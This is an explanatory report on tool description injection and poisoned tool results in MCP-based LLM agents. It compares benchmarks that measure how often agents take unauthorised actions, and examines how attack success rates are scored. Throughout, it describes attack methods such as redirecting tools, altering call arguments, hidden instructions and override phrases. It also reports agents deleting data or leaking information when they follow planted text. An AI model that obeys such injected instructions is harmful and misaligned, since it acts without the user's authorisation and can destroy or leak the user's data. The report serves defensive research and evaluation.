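# Tool description injection and unconfirmed tool chaining in LLM agents: measured rates of unauthorised actions

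## How agents use tools, and where outside text and human approval come in

A language model on its own only produces text, so developers let it act by connecting it to tools, which are pieces of software that search a mailbox, edit a file or send a payment. To use a tool, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and fills in its arguments (the values the tool needs, such as a date or an address). Ordinary software around the model then carries out the request. An agent is a language model that works on a task by making tool calls in a loop and reading the results.

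Much of the text an agent reads comes from third parties, including web pages, emails, shared files and tool descriptions. Some of its tools can also do lasting harm. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, count a tool as destructive if some call to it can send messages, move money, run arbitrary commands, or permanently delete or overwrite data. If the model follows an instruction in third-party text, it may take an unauthorised action, meaning a tool call that the user neither requested nor approved. Whether that happens depends on how the model responds to the text and whether anyone has a chance to stop the call.

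### The agent loop

OpenAI describes tool calling as a five-step conversation between an application and a model. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, and the application runs the matching code. The application then sends the model the tool definitions, the original request, the call and its output. The model's next reply may be an answer for the user or another call. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes a default setting in which Claude determines on each turn whether to call a tool or answer directly. A user may therefore type one sentence and leave every later choice of action to the model.

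Most useful work involves tool chaining, in which the model uses the result of one call to choose the next call or fill in its arguments. For example, an agent that books a table has to find the restaurant first. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, relies on chaining. In an example from its guidance for tool designers, one tool creates a shopping cart and returns an identifier, which the model has to copy into each later call. The protocol treats such identifiers as ordinary strings, both in results and in arguments.

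MCP divides the work between servers and hosts. A server offers tools, such as ones for reading and editing a calendar. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls to the servers. Technical documents often use "client" for the part of the host that connects to one server. The host fetches the tool list from each server, and one user may connect servers from several unrelated publishers in the same session.

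### Three entry points for outside text

Each entry in a tool list consists of tool metadata, which is the name, description, parameter schema and annotations that describe the tool to the model. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies three places where text controlled by a server reaches the model, and it matches each to a stage of the work.

The tool description is free prose with no length limit, and the model uses it when planning which tool to use. The parameter schema is a structured list of the arguments a tool accepts, and each argument can carry its own explanatory text, which the model uses when it fills in a call. Both arrive together in the tool list. The tool result arrives after a call has run, and the model reads it before choosing the next step. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, all three enter the model's context (all the text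 from which it writes its next reply) word for word, and the framework does not check them first.

A tool result can contain text from many sources, so even a mail server working as intended can return a message that an attacker wrote. Under the MCP specification, hosts should pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself, which means a server's error messages can also carry text to the model. Shaikh and Montaruli also list less common routes, including prompt templates that a server supplies.

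### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Before the model processes this material, software joins it into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that the model takes as input. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains the underlying problem that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably rank those instructions by origin. Willison, a developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database.

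In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the two attacks have a similar cause but need different remedies. A database treats commands and stored values differently, so programmers can use parameterised queries, which guarantee that it never interprets a value as a command. A language model makes no such distinction and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and recommends limiting what a misled model can do.

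Developers label the parts of the input. A system message carries the operator's policy, a user message the request, and a tool message the result, and companies train models to prioritise them in that order. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested how much these labels affect which instruction a model follows. They gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and varied only the position, role and label of each line. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the model followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either one. When the lines were in separate messages, the share fell to between 23% and 63%. In tasks about choosing a tool or a file location, models followed an operator's policy at the start of the input over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was in its official system or developer message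 than when it was labelled text in a user message. This was true of every model, with its thinking mode on or off.

When the user's instruction conflicted with one in a tool result, Qwen3-14B without its thinking mode followed the user only 52.57% of the time. The figure for the larger Qwen3.5-27B was 76.17%. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of replies that picked a side in a two-way conflict mentioned the conflict or hedged. The study used harmless instructions, such as how to capitalise field names, and tested no closed commercial models, so these percentages do not measure how often attacks succeed. They do show that role labels only weakly predict which instruction a model will follow, at least in these model families.

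Tool descriptions make it even harder to separate instructions from data, because they are meant to direct the model. Anthropic's *Define tools* advises developers to write at least three or four sentences per tool and to explain when the model should and should not use it. Anthropic's software then puts the tool definitions in the system prompt, before the developer's own instructions. A hostile sentence in a description therefore has a privileged position and looks much like the legitimate sentences around it.

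Operating systems solved a related problem by marking regions of memory as either data or runnable code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) draws this comparison and reports that language models have no widely adopted equivalent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current methods of separating instructions from data as best-effort heuristics. It adds that even perfect separation would leave a gap, because false data can reach a tool's arguments without the model obeying any instruction in that data. For example, an agent that copies an account number from a forged invoice into a payment has followed only its user's instructions.

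### Poisoned documents and poisoned descriptions

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, someone plants instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications built with GPT-4. In Bing Chat's browser sidebar, text on a web page affected the model even when the reader couldn't see it. A file, page, message or tool result that carries such instructions is a poisoned document.

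Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) applied the idea to tool metadata and demonstrated it against the coding agent Cursor. The company called the technique "tool poisoning", a name that is now common, but "tool description injection" is more descriptive.

A poisoned document, such as a page or message, has no effect until the agent opens it, so users whose tasks never involve it are not exposed. A poisoned tool description enters the context with the tool list, before the model starts any task, and stays there as long as the host includes that tool. It can affect the agent even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. Invariant Labs showed that a description from one server can change how the agent uses a tool from another, trusted server. A log of tool calls would then list only the trusted tool.

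Users also have difficulty noticing a malicious tool description. They can open a suspicious email, but many hosts show only a shortened version of a tool description or none at all. Inspecting the description at installation gives limited protection because MCP lets a server change its tool list, so a publisher can rewrite a harmless description after the user has approved it.

Description injection requires more of the attacker than planting a document does. In Shaikh and Montaruli's threat model, the attacker has to publish a server and get the victim to install it. To plant a document, an attacker can sometimes just send an email or a meeting invitation to someone whose agent will read it.

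### The two points at which a person can be asked

In the strict sense, human confirmation means that a call cannot run unless a person approves it outside the model. Yao and colleagues identify two points where MCP software can obtain this approval. The host can prompt the user before it forwards the call. If it doesn't, the server can ask the user through the host after receiving the call, using a feature called elicitation.

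Elicitation, in which a server asks the user a question, works only if the host supports it. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, a host that supports elicitation must declare this with each request, and the user must be able to accept, decline or dismiss the question. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, since the version of 28 July 2026 the server returns its question as the result of the call, and the host repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Previously, the server opened a separate request in the middle of the call.

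If the host does not support elicitation, the specification lets the server either refuse or go ahead. Yao and colleagues describe a database server whose tool for deleting a whole database asks the user to confirm, but runs without asking if the host cannot relay the question. The server cannot detect whether the host has already shown its own prompt. As a fallback, some servers require the call to set a confirmation argument to "true". Yao and colleagues do not count this as human confirmation, because the model fills in the arguments and can supply this one too.

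The 28 July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification states that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny tool calls, which in technical standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement. It also recommends that hosts show confirmation prompts and display a call's inputs before sending it. The protocol does not block a host that does neither, and most of the open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues examined have no approval step by default.

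### Annotations are hints

A server can attach optional labels, called annotations, that describe a tool's behaviour. In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) described the four annotations that relate to risk and gave the value a host should assume when each is missing.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Assumed if missing | Possible response by the host |
|---|---|---|---|
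| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Warn before running |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

By default, a host should cautiously assume that an unlabelled tool may destroy data and may bring in outside text. The project also reports that many servers omit the labels and that hosts differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

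A tool annotated as destructive runs like any other unless the host acts on the annotation. Servers write their own annotations, and a dishonest server can mark a tool that deletes data as read-only, so hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. During the design review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a flag it cannot trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it. If a host trusts a read-only annotation, it may show one fewer confirmation prompt.

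### A calendar request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicates and cancelled meetings from next week's calendar. The host is connected to a calendar server and a notes server. The user installed the notes server months ago, and this task does not need it.

| Step | Outside text that enters | Where a person could be asked |
|---|---|---|
| The host loads both tool lists | Descriptions and schema text from both servers, including the unused notes server | When installing a server, which is not approval of any particular call |
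| The user types the request | None | Not applicable |
| The model proposes a call to list next week's events | None new; the schema text already loaded guides the choice of dates | Host prompt, which the host may skip if it trusts a read-only label |
| The calendar server returns the events | Titles and descriptions, some by people who sent invitations | No standard point |
| The model picks an event and proposes to delete it | None new; the event's identifier comes from the previous result | Host prompt before the call leaves |
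| The server receives the deletion call | If it asks for confirmation, the wording of its question, addressed to the user | Elicitation, if the host supports it |
| The server reports the outcome, and the model continues or finishes | The text of the report, including any error message | Again before each further deletion |

An instruction hidden in a note's tool description would be present from the first row. One hidden in a meeting invitation would enter at the fourth row, and only if the invitation fell in the week the user asked about. Either way, the harmful call could look almost the same as a legitimate one, because the user did ask for deletions, the tool is the right one, and only the event's identifier differs. If the approval prompt named the tool but not the event, the user could not tell whether the call would delete a cancelled meeting or one that a stranger had picked out.

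## How audits score an unauthorised action

Suppose one of the invitations in the calendar example contains a planted instruction to delete the user's appointment with a lawyer. The agent might say it will delete the appointment but never try, send a deletion call that the server rejects, or delete the appointment. Testers differ on which of these outcomes they count as a successful attack. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of scored test runs in which the agent did what the planted text asked.

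### A ladder of events

| Event | In the calendar example | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The model states an intention | It writes that it will delete the appointment | The transcript |
| The model emits a call | It requests a deletion with the appointment's identifier | The transcript or the host's log |
| The call runs | The calendar server carries out the request | The server's log |
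| An outside instrument records an effect | A mail server run by the testers receives the cancellation notice | A program independent of the agent |
| The user's data change or are lost | The appointment is gone | A comparison of the calendar before and after |

An attack success rate may count the calls an agent emitted or the data that changed, and the two measures can differ widely. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, reports a 52.4% rate of engaging with injected pop-ups and a 17.1% rate of achieving the attacker's goal. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites a similar gap in WASP, an earlier web benchmark, where attacks diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases but agents completed the attacker's full goal in at most 16%.

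Whether a tool call runs after the model emits it depends largely on the server. When Yao and colleagues planted an instruction to delete a note, all 180 resulting attempts succeeded on a server with no confirmation step. On a server that required a confirmation argument, 127 of 169 attempts succeeded when the planted text did not mention the argument.

Hao and Tan (2026) point out in *MCP Pitfall Lab* that an agent's own account of its actions is weak evidence, because it can omit, rename or misdescribe the tools the agent called. In a laboratory, "lost data" usually means planted test data. For example, the deletion tool that Yao and colleagues built removed an entry from a list in memory.

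### The formula and its denominator

Shaikh and Montaruli calculate the rate as follows:

attack success rate = successes / (successes + resisted runs)

Runs that end in an error, such as a service failure, are excluded from both the numerator and the denominator of the rate. In a hypothetical test of 100 runs, 5 end in errors. Of the remaining 95, the model emits the harmful call in 40, the call executes in 36, and an outside instrument confirms the effect in 9.

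| Quantity (invented example) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scored runs in which the model emits the call | 40 / 95 | 42.1% |
| Scored runs in which the call runs | 36 / 95 | 37.9% |
| Emitted calls that run | 36 / 40 | 90% |
| Scored runs with a confirmed effect | 9 / 95 | 9.5% |
| Calls that run, counting errors as resisted | 36 / 100 | 36% |
| Calls that run, counting errors as successes | 41 / 100 | 41% |

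A headline of 90% and a headline of 9.5% could both be accurate accounts of this test.

How an audit counts errors often has little effect on the overall rate but a large effect on the rate for a single model. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, counting all 237 errors as resisted attacks would lower the overall rate from 22.9% to 22.4%, and counting them all as successes would raise it to 24.9%. Counting errors as successes would raise Claude Fable 5's rate from 0.4% to 13.5%. Its errors came from the provider's content filter, which blocked the request before the model produced any output. Few people would call that a successful attack, so 13.5% is best read as an upper bound.

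Weak models often produce output that no scoring rule can interpret. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of indirect prompt injection, therefore reports one attack rate among valid outputs and another among all outputs. It treats an output as invalid if it breaks the required format, needlessly repeats the user's tool call or has no real content. Counting such outputs as resistance would make a model that produces unusable output look secure. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) counts a condition as unmet if the automatic check for it fails with an error, which can likewise only lower the attack rate.

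### Oracles

An oracle is the rule or instrument that decides whether a run counts as a success for the attack. The simplest kind checks the text of the call. Zhan and colleagues start each test after the agent has fetched the poisoned content, then read its next action from its output without running any tool. Data theft counts as a success only if the agent requests the private data, which GPT-4 generates, and then sends it to the attacker. An agent built on GPT-4 took the first step in 32.7% of valid cases and both steps in 31.9%. This method is easy to repeat, but it doesn't show whether a real server would have accepted the call.

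An audit also has to check the arguments of a tool call. In a case study by Hao and Tan, an agent exposed to a poisoned tool description called the tool that could leak data in all five runs, but never with the attacker's destination. An audit that checked only the tool's name would have counted five successful attacks instead of none.

Other oracles inspect the state of the test environment. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark, simulates settings such as banking and office work and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which uses AgentDojo to test a defence, notes that a transfer to the wrong account doesn't count as a successful attack under this check, even if the agent was trying to do what the attacker asked. The user would still lose the money. State checks therefore measure an agent's ability to carry out the attacker's instructions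 as well as its willingness to follow them, and AgentDojo's own results include weak models that failed to achieve the attacker's goal even when the injection worked.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reconstructs the final state from the log by replaying, in order, every successful call that changed something. It uses no language model as judge, and anyone with the log can reproduce the verdict without the live environment. The method ignores read-only calls, so an agent that opens a private file and does nothing else is not penalised.

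An outside receipt is evidence from an instrument that the agent's software does not control. Shaikh and Montaruli, for example, combine call matching with their own web server, which logs every request it receives. A logged request proves that the call reached the attacker's address. A missing request does not rule out a harmful call, because in many of their runs the call went to a stand-in tool that never contacted the network.

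Testers often use a language model as a judge when an outcome, such as whether an email gives away a secret, is hard to check with a fixed rule. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, software extracts the relevant field, such as the text of the emails sent to one person, sends Claude Sonnet 4 a yes-or-no question about it three times, and takes the majority answer. The judge does not receive the rest of the run or the name of the model under test. In *LivePI* (2026), GPT-5.3 receives the full record of the run and any evidence from automatic checks. It gives one verdict on whether the agent followed the attacker or took concrete steps towards doing so, and another on whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

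A judge's mistakes can create differences between models that are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show this for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce content its developer prohibits. The arithmetic holds for any judge:

expected measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

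In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes. On the second, it catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes. When the true rate is low, most of the successes a judge reports can be false alarms. If attacks succeed in 1% of runs, a judge that catches every success but also flags 5% of harmless runs will report a rate of about 6%.

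### The validators in MCP Pitfall Lab

Hao and Tan use two automatic validators that read the log of protocol messages and the state of the test environment. The confidentiality validator records a violation when sensitive content from a protected source reaches a destination the attacker controls. The integrity validator records one when the agent calls a high-impact tool with a target or other argument chosen by the attacker, without passing the required policy checks, so a payment call can count before any money moves. Either kind of violation counts only if the log links it to the planted content, which excludes the agent's unrelated mistakes.

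The benchmark has three workflows (email, documents and cryptocurrency), three families of attack and twelve templates for the planted text. Each combination has two versions, one with a single point of entry and one with several combined, and each version runs three times. That makes 648 runs per model and 2,592 for the four models tested. Thirteen runs ended in errors, and the attack succeeded in 31.9% of the remaining 2,579.

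| Attack family | All four models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tool descriptions or schemas | 22.6% | 18.3% (GPT-4.1-nano) | 25.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Malicious server added to the agent's tools | 34.5% | 26.4% (GPT-4.1-mini) | 40.7% (GPT-4.1-nano) |
| Instructions hidden in an image | 38.7% | 22.9% (GPT-4.1-nano) | 51.7% (GPT-4.1-mini) |

GPT-4.1-nano was the most vulnerable model to malicious servers but the least vulnerable to the other two attack families, so no single ranking of the four models holds for all three. Attacks with several points of entry succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 36.5% for attacks with one. Hao and Tan suggest that the extra steps give an attack more chances to fail.

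The overall rate is weak evidence about current products, because all four models date from 2024 or 2025 and the servers were deliberately built with common security mistakes, such as accepting any recipient for a message.

### Scoring the user's task as well

Some benchmarks also score the user's task, because an agent that refuses every request is secure but useless. In *MCP-SafetyBench*, Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025) run separate evaluators for the task and the attack on the same log, so each run gets one label for task success and another for attack success. In one case, the user asks who holds shares in Johnson & Johnson, and a poisoned tool description changes the stock symbol to Tesla's, so the task fails and the attack succeeds. In a stealthier attack, both can succeed, and a user who looked only at the answer would notice nothing wrong.

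Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, merge the two results into one number, which they call net resilient performance:

net resilient performance = share of user tasks completed under attack × (1 − attack success rate)

GPT-5 completed 84.33% of tasks and 37.17% of attacks succeeded, so its score is 0.8433 × (1 − 0.3717), or about 53%. A model scores zero if it completes no tasks or if every attack succeeds. A model that completes 60% of tasks with a 10% attack success rate scores 54%, the same as one that completes 90% with a 40% attack success rate, although someone choosing an agent to handle payments would probably not consider them equal.

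The product equals the share of runs that were both useful and safe only if the two outcomes are independent. In one MSB attack, a malicious tool has an unnecessary parameter for the name of the model, and the agent leaks the name by filling it in, so the same call does the user's work and leaks the name. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 92.5% of tasks under this attack, and the attack succeeded 92.5% of the time. The product is 6.9%, but the share of runs that were both useful and safe was probably close to zero.

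The MSB score also combines results measured in different ways. For five of the six attacker goals, the benchmark inspects the workspace, for example to check whether a phone number has changed. For the sixth, leaking the model name, it checks the call log. The attack type with the highest average success rate is among those scored from the call log. A user task counts as complete if the agent called the tools it needed, regardless of the quality of the answer. In four of the twelve attack types, the malicious tool never does any useful work, so task completion is not meaningful. Each model's published averages therefore combine task completion over the other eight types with an attack rate over all twelve.

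### What a pooled rate hides

A rate pooled across models may not match the rate of any one model. The five models that Yao and colleagues tested carried out 479 injected deletions in 1,200 runs, or 40%. One model carried out none, and excluding it raises the rate to 50%. The most vulnerable model, GPT-4o-mini, carried out 215 in 240 runs, or 90%. Pooling attack types causes the same problem. In MCP-SafetyBench, one type succeeded 13% of the time and another succeeded every time.

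A large number of runs can also come from only a few scenarios. Yao and colleagues ran each model 80 times per condition, but used only four planted texts, trying each one five times in each of four software kits for building agents. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently a model responds to it, but gives little evidence of how the model would respond to other scenarios. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their full test twice, the overall rates differed by only 0.1 percentage points, which is good evidence that the measurement is stable, but a different set of attacks could still have given a very different rate.

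Testers seldom choose attacks at random. AgentDojo's main comparison uses a template that had worked well in preliminary experiments. Zhan and colleagues found that about 30% of their generated attack instructions lacked details the tool needed, and they added these by hand so that a failed attack would mean the model had resisted it. These choices are sensible for comparing models, but the resulting rates apply to attacks that testers selected or repaired, and real attempts may be clumsier.

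Real attackers can also try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with up to 64 attempts that an attacker could adapt to the agent's responses. Attack success rates ranged from 0.49% to 4.00% across the agents with the fixed injection, and from 30.66% to 95.41% with adaptive attempts. The fixed injection succeeded less often against GPT-5.5 (0.49%) than against Sonnet 5 (2.05%), but adaptive attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.5 (65.23%) than against Sonnet 5 (30.66%).

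Even without adaptation, counting a goal as achieved if any attempt works raises the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. In its test with fixed attacks, *Render Before Reading* counts a pairing of user task and attacker goal as a success if at least one template works.

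When a small sample contains no successful injections, the true rate is still quite uncertain. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model that made no injected deletions in Yao and colleagues' tests, scored 0 of 80 in each condition. If the runs were independent and the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^80, which is 5% when p is about 3.7%. At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 3.7%. But the runs were not fully independent. If runs with the same planted text always had the same outcome, the 80 runs would amount to four observations, one per text, and the upper limit would be about 53%.

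Rarer failures need much larger tests. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence takes 299 independent runs without a failure. Even 520 clean runs barely help to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, since they change the odds between the two by a factor of only 0.77.

A success rate of zero can also reflect how the testers set up the agent. In *Render Before Reading*, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded under the default system prompt, but the logs showed that the agent often put off financial actions because details were missing. The experiments therefore used a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. Asking the user is a safeguard in everyday use, so results under the second prompt apply to agents set up to work without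 asking.

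## Benchmarks of poisoned tool descriptions

In a typical test of tool description injection, an agent receives an ordinary request and a list of tools, one of which has planted instructions in its entry. Research groups have published several collections of such tests since 2025. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, so most of the scores are out of date, but they still show which conditions raise or lower the rate of unauthorised actions.

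### Six test designs

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox* from 353 real tools on 45 live MCP servers. For each test, they added a poisoned tool to one server's tool list, put the list in the model's system prompt and gave the model a harmless request. They then recorded the tool calls the model generated, including the arguments. They tested 20 model settings, counting reasoning mode on and off as separate settings. The number of test cases varies between versions of the paper. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) give 1,348 in the AAAI proceedings, while a preprint gives 1,312 but lists counts for three attack types that add up to 1,497.

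MSB covers more of the agent loop. Its 12 attack types use tool names, descriptions, parameters and results, as well as poisoned files, and the tools actually run. Zhang and colleagues altered real tools to make 405 hostile ones, then combined these with 65 user tasks and six attacker goals to produce 2,000 test cases.

MCP-SafetyBench has 245 cases, which take several steps and can involve several servers. Zong and colleagues drew them from five domains (web browsing, finance, navigation, code repositories and web search) and paired each with one of 20 attack types. About three-quarters of the attacks come from a server. In the others, the attacker controls the user's input or part of the host.

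In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested commercial products: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's MCP host with GPT-4.1, and the coding assistant Cursor. They tried 17 types of attack, running each one 15 times on every product it applied to.

In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the MCP-TDP benchmark in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they reset before each case. The benchmark has 32 cases, and each of eight models attempted every case five times. Scripts searched for traces of the attack, such as a new file or a logged network request, and a person checked the scripts' findings.

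Web pages can also offer tools to agents through a new protocol called WebMCP. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) simulated a third-party script, such as advertising code, that adds or replaces tools on a page during the agent's session. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. Theirs is the only one of the six studies to test models that were recent in mid-2026.

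| Benchmark | Size | What counts as a success | Headline attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox (Wang and colleagues) | 1,348 cases, 20 model settings | The model requests the harmful call | Average about 37%, highest 72.8% |
| MSB (Zhang and colleagues) | 2,000 cases, 10 models | The workspace shows the effect or, for one goal, the call log shows a leak | Average 40.4%, highest 60.9% |
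| MCP-SafetyBench (Zong and colleagues) | 245 cases, 13 models | A detector written for that attack finds its signature in the log | Average 39.9%, highest 48.2% |
| MCPSecBench (Yang and colleagues) | 17 attack types, 3 products | The attack breaks one of the testers' security rules | 100% for tool poisoning on all three products |
| MCP-TDP (Liu and colleagues) | 32 cases, 8 models | The harmful side effect appears in the sandbox | Average 88.2%, highest 99.7% |
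| WebMCP study (Lee and colleagues) | 10 attack conditions, 3 models | The agent calls the hostile tool and task data reach the attacker's address | Average 59%, highest 78%, for description injection |

### Why the rows do not form a ranking

A model's attack success rate can vary widely between benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate is 34.3% in MCPTox, 33.1% in MCP-SafetyBench and 89.3% in MCP-TDP. GPT-4o-mini's rate is 61.8% in MCPTox but 2.6% on the MSB cases where the malicious instruction is in a tool description.

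MCPTox counts an attack as successful once the model requests the call, while MCP-TDP requires evidence of an effect. MCP-TDP's stricter rule should produce lower rates, but its rates are much higher, so the choice of attacks and the software around the model probably matter more than scoring in this comparison.

Only MCPTox and MCP-TDP cover poisoned descriptions alone; the other benchmarks also include different kinds of attack. In one MCPSecBench attack, the attacker alters messages on the network between host and server. This attack succeeded in every trial on all three products, and training a model to distrust tool descriptions would not prevent it.

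In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) object that tests of complete agents do not separate the model's susceptibility from the effects of guardrails, orchestration software and general ability. They held the surrounding software fixed and changed only the model that selects tools. The average attack success rate was 64.4% across nine models, 25 attack types and 3,375 trials. This design makes comparisons between models fairer, but some of the attacks succeeded partly outside the model's view or control, so the average does not purely measure the models' susceptibility.

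### What agents did in MCPTox

Attack success rates across the 20 settings in MCPTox range from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. In a successful attack, the agent carries out the planted action with a legitimate tool from the same list, so a permission system that restricts only new tools may not stop it.

Wang and colleagues wrote three kinds of instruction. The first uses a tool that seems to offer what the user asked for, such as the current time, but sends the agent to a more powerful, unrelated tool. The second sets a general rule, such as making an extra harmful call whenever a request involves files. The third changes one argument of the call the user intended, such as the recipient of an email.

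Attacks that changed an argument in a call succeeded most often, at 46.7% on average, compared with 26.7% for attacks that used general rules to add a call. A changed argument is hard to notice because the user asked for the call and only one detail is wrong.

Adding stock phrases that demand attention or tell the model to disregard earlier instructions raised the average success rate by only 2.0 or 2.6 percentage points. The effect on a single model could be large and in the opposite direction. With one of these phrases, the success rate of changed arguments against Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 47.7% to 6.4%.

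Wang and colleagues separate failed attacks that the agent ignored from those it refused. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest refusal rate, explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases. In most failed attacks, the agent did what the user had asked. They conclude that safety training offers little protection here, because the harmful action is an ordinary use of a trusted tool. That is reasonable, but an agent that recognised the injected instruction and silently disregarded it would also count as having ignored it, so the refusal rate is a lower limit on how often models noticed something wrong.

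In another 18.9% of the failures, the agent called the poisoned tool itself. MCPTox does not count this as a successful attack, because the agent did not carry out the planted action. But on a real system, the call would send its arguments to a server that the attacker controls.

### Descriptions and documents as separate routes

Many papers treat poisoned tool descriptions as a form of indirect prompt injection. Wang and colleagues tested whether attack texts written for tool results also work in tool descriptions. When they put such texts from InjecAgent in tool descriptions, Qwen3-8B followed 0.1% of them with reasoning on and 0.0% with reasoning off, compared with 41.8% and 14.0% for MCPTox's own descriptions. The test did not measure whether a model's score on poisoned documents predicts its response to poisoned descriptions.

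They suggest this is because a tool result is the newest text in the context when the model picks its next step, while a description is one entry among many. A bare command in a description has no evident connection to the user's request, and the model ignores it.

The experiment shows that text designed for one route can fail completely on the other, so an audit that reuses document attacks may greatly understate the risk from descriptions. It doesn't show that hostile text is less dangerous in descriptions than in tool results, because it used one small model and did not test MCPTox's texts in tool results.

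MSB provides broader evidence because it tested ten models on both routes with the same five attacker goals. The two OpenAI models have almost opposite results.

| Where the instruction appears | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 2.6% | 48.9% | 20.2% |
| Tool result posing as a message from the user | 91.8% | 0.3% | 45.7% |
| Tool result posing as an error message | 64.9% | 1.3% | 39.2% |

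The text around each goal also differed between the routes, so location may not be the only cause. Still, testing GPT-5 only with these two kinds of hostile tool results would have made it look almost immune and missed a weakness that affected nearly half of the description tests.

### Rates by stage and type of attack

Zhang and colleagues assign their single-method attacks to three stages: planning, calling a tool and handling its result. Seven other attack types combine two methods. The averages below weight each attack type equally.

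| Stage | Method | Average over ten models | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Instruction in a tool description | 20.2% | 66.9% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Calling a tool | Parameter that requests unnecessary information | 76.5% | 98.8% (GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Handling a result | False user message, false error or poisoned file | 35.0% | 91.8% (GPT-4o-mini, false user message) |
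| Combined attacks | Seven pairings | 40.4% | 95.4% (GPT-4o-mini, two pairings) |

The rate for calling a tool is high, but the only information leaked is the name of the language model. Three of the 12 attack types have this goal, and without them the overall average falls from 40.4% to 34.6%. The paper's introduction gives a peak of 75.83%, which matches no entry in its results table.

MCP-SafetyBench shows a similar spread within a single category, tool poisoning. Descriptions that redirect the agent to another tool succeeded in 70.6% of cases, while the other five kinds averaged 19.1%. For descriptions containing shell commands, the success rate was 83.9% against o4-mini and 3.2% against Claude 4.0 Sonnet. A single "tool poisoning" score for either model would depend heavily on how many cases of each kind the testers wrote.

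In MCP-SafetyBench, attacks on the host were the most successful, with an average success rate of 81.9%. In these cases the attacker can alter the user's intent, forge identity information, change messages or replay old ones. Forging identity information succeeded every time against all 13 models. An attacker on the host has far more access than the publisher of a tool, and attacks from servers had an average success rate of 33.5%.

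Zong and colleagues also varied the number of servers, using GPT-4.1 on financial tasks. The attack success rate rose from 43.4% with two servers to 45.3% with three and 47.2% with four. There were 53 tasks, so each increase is one more successful attack. The trend may be real, but this is very weak evidence for it.

The results for commercial products are just as uneven. In MCPSecBench, tool poisoning succeeded in all 15 trials on each of three products, including Claude Desktop, which refused every prompt injection that arrived through the client. If the trials were independent, 15 successes out of 15 would be compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate as low as 82%.

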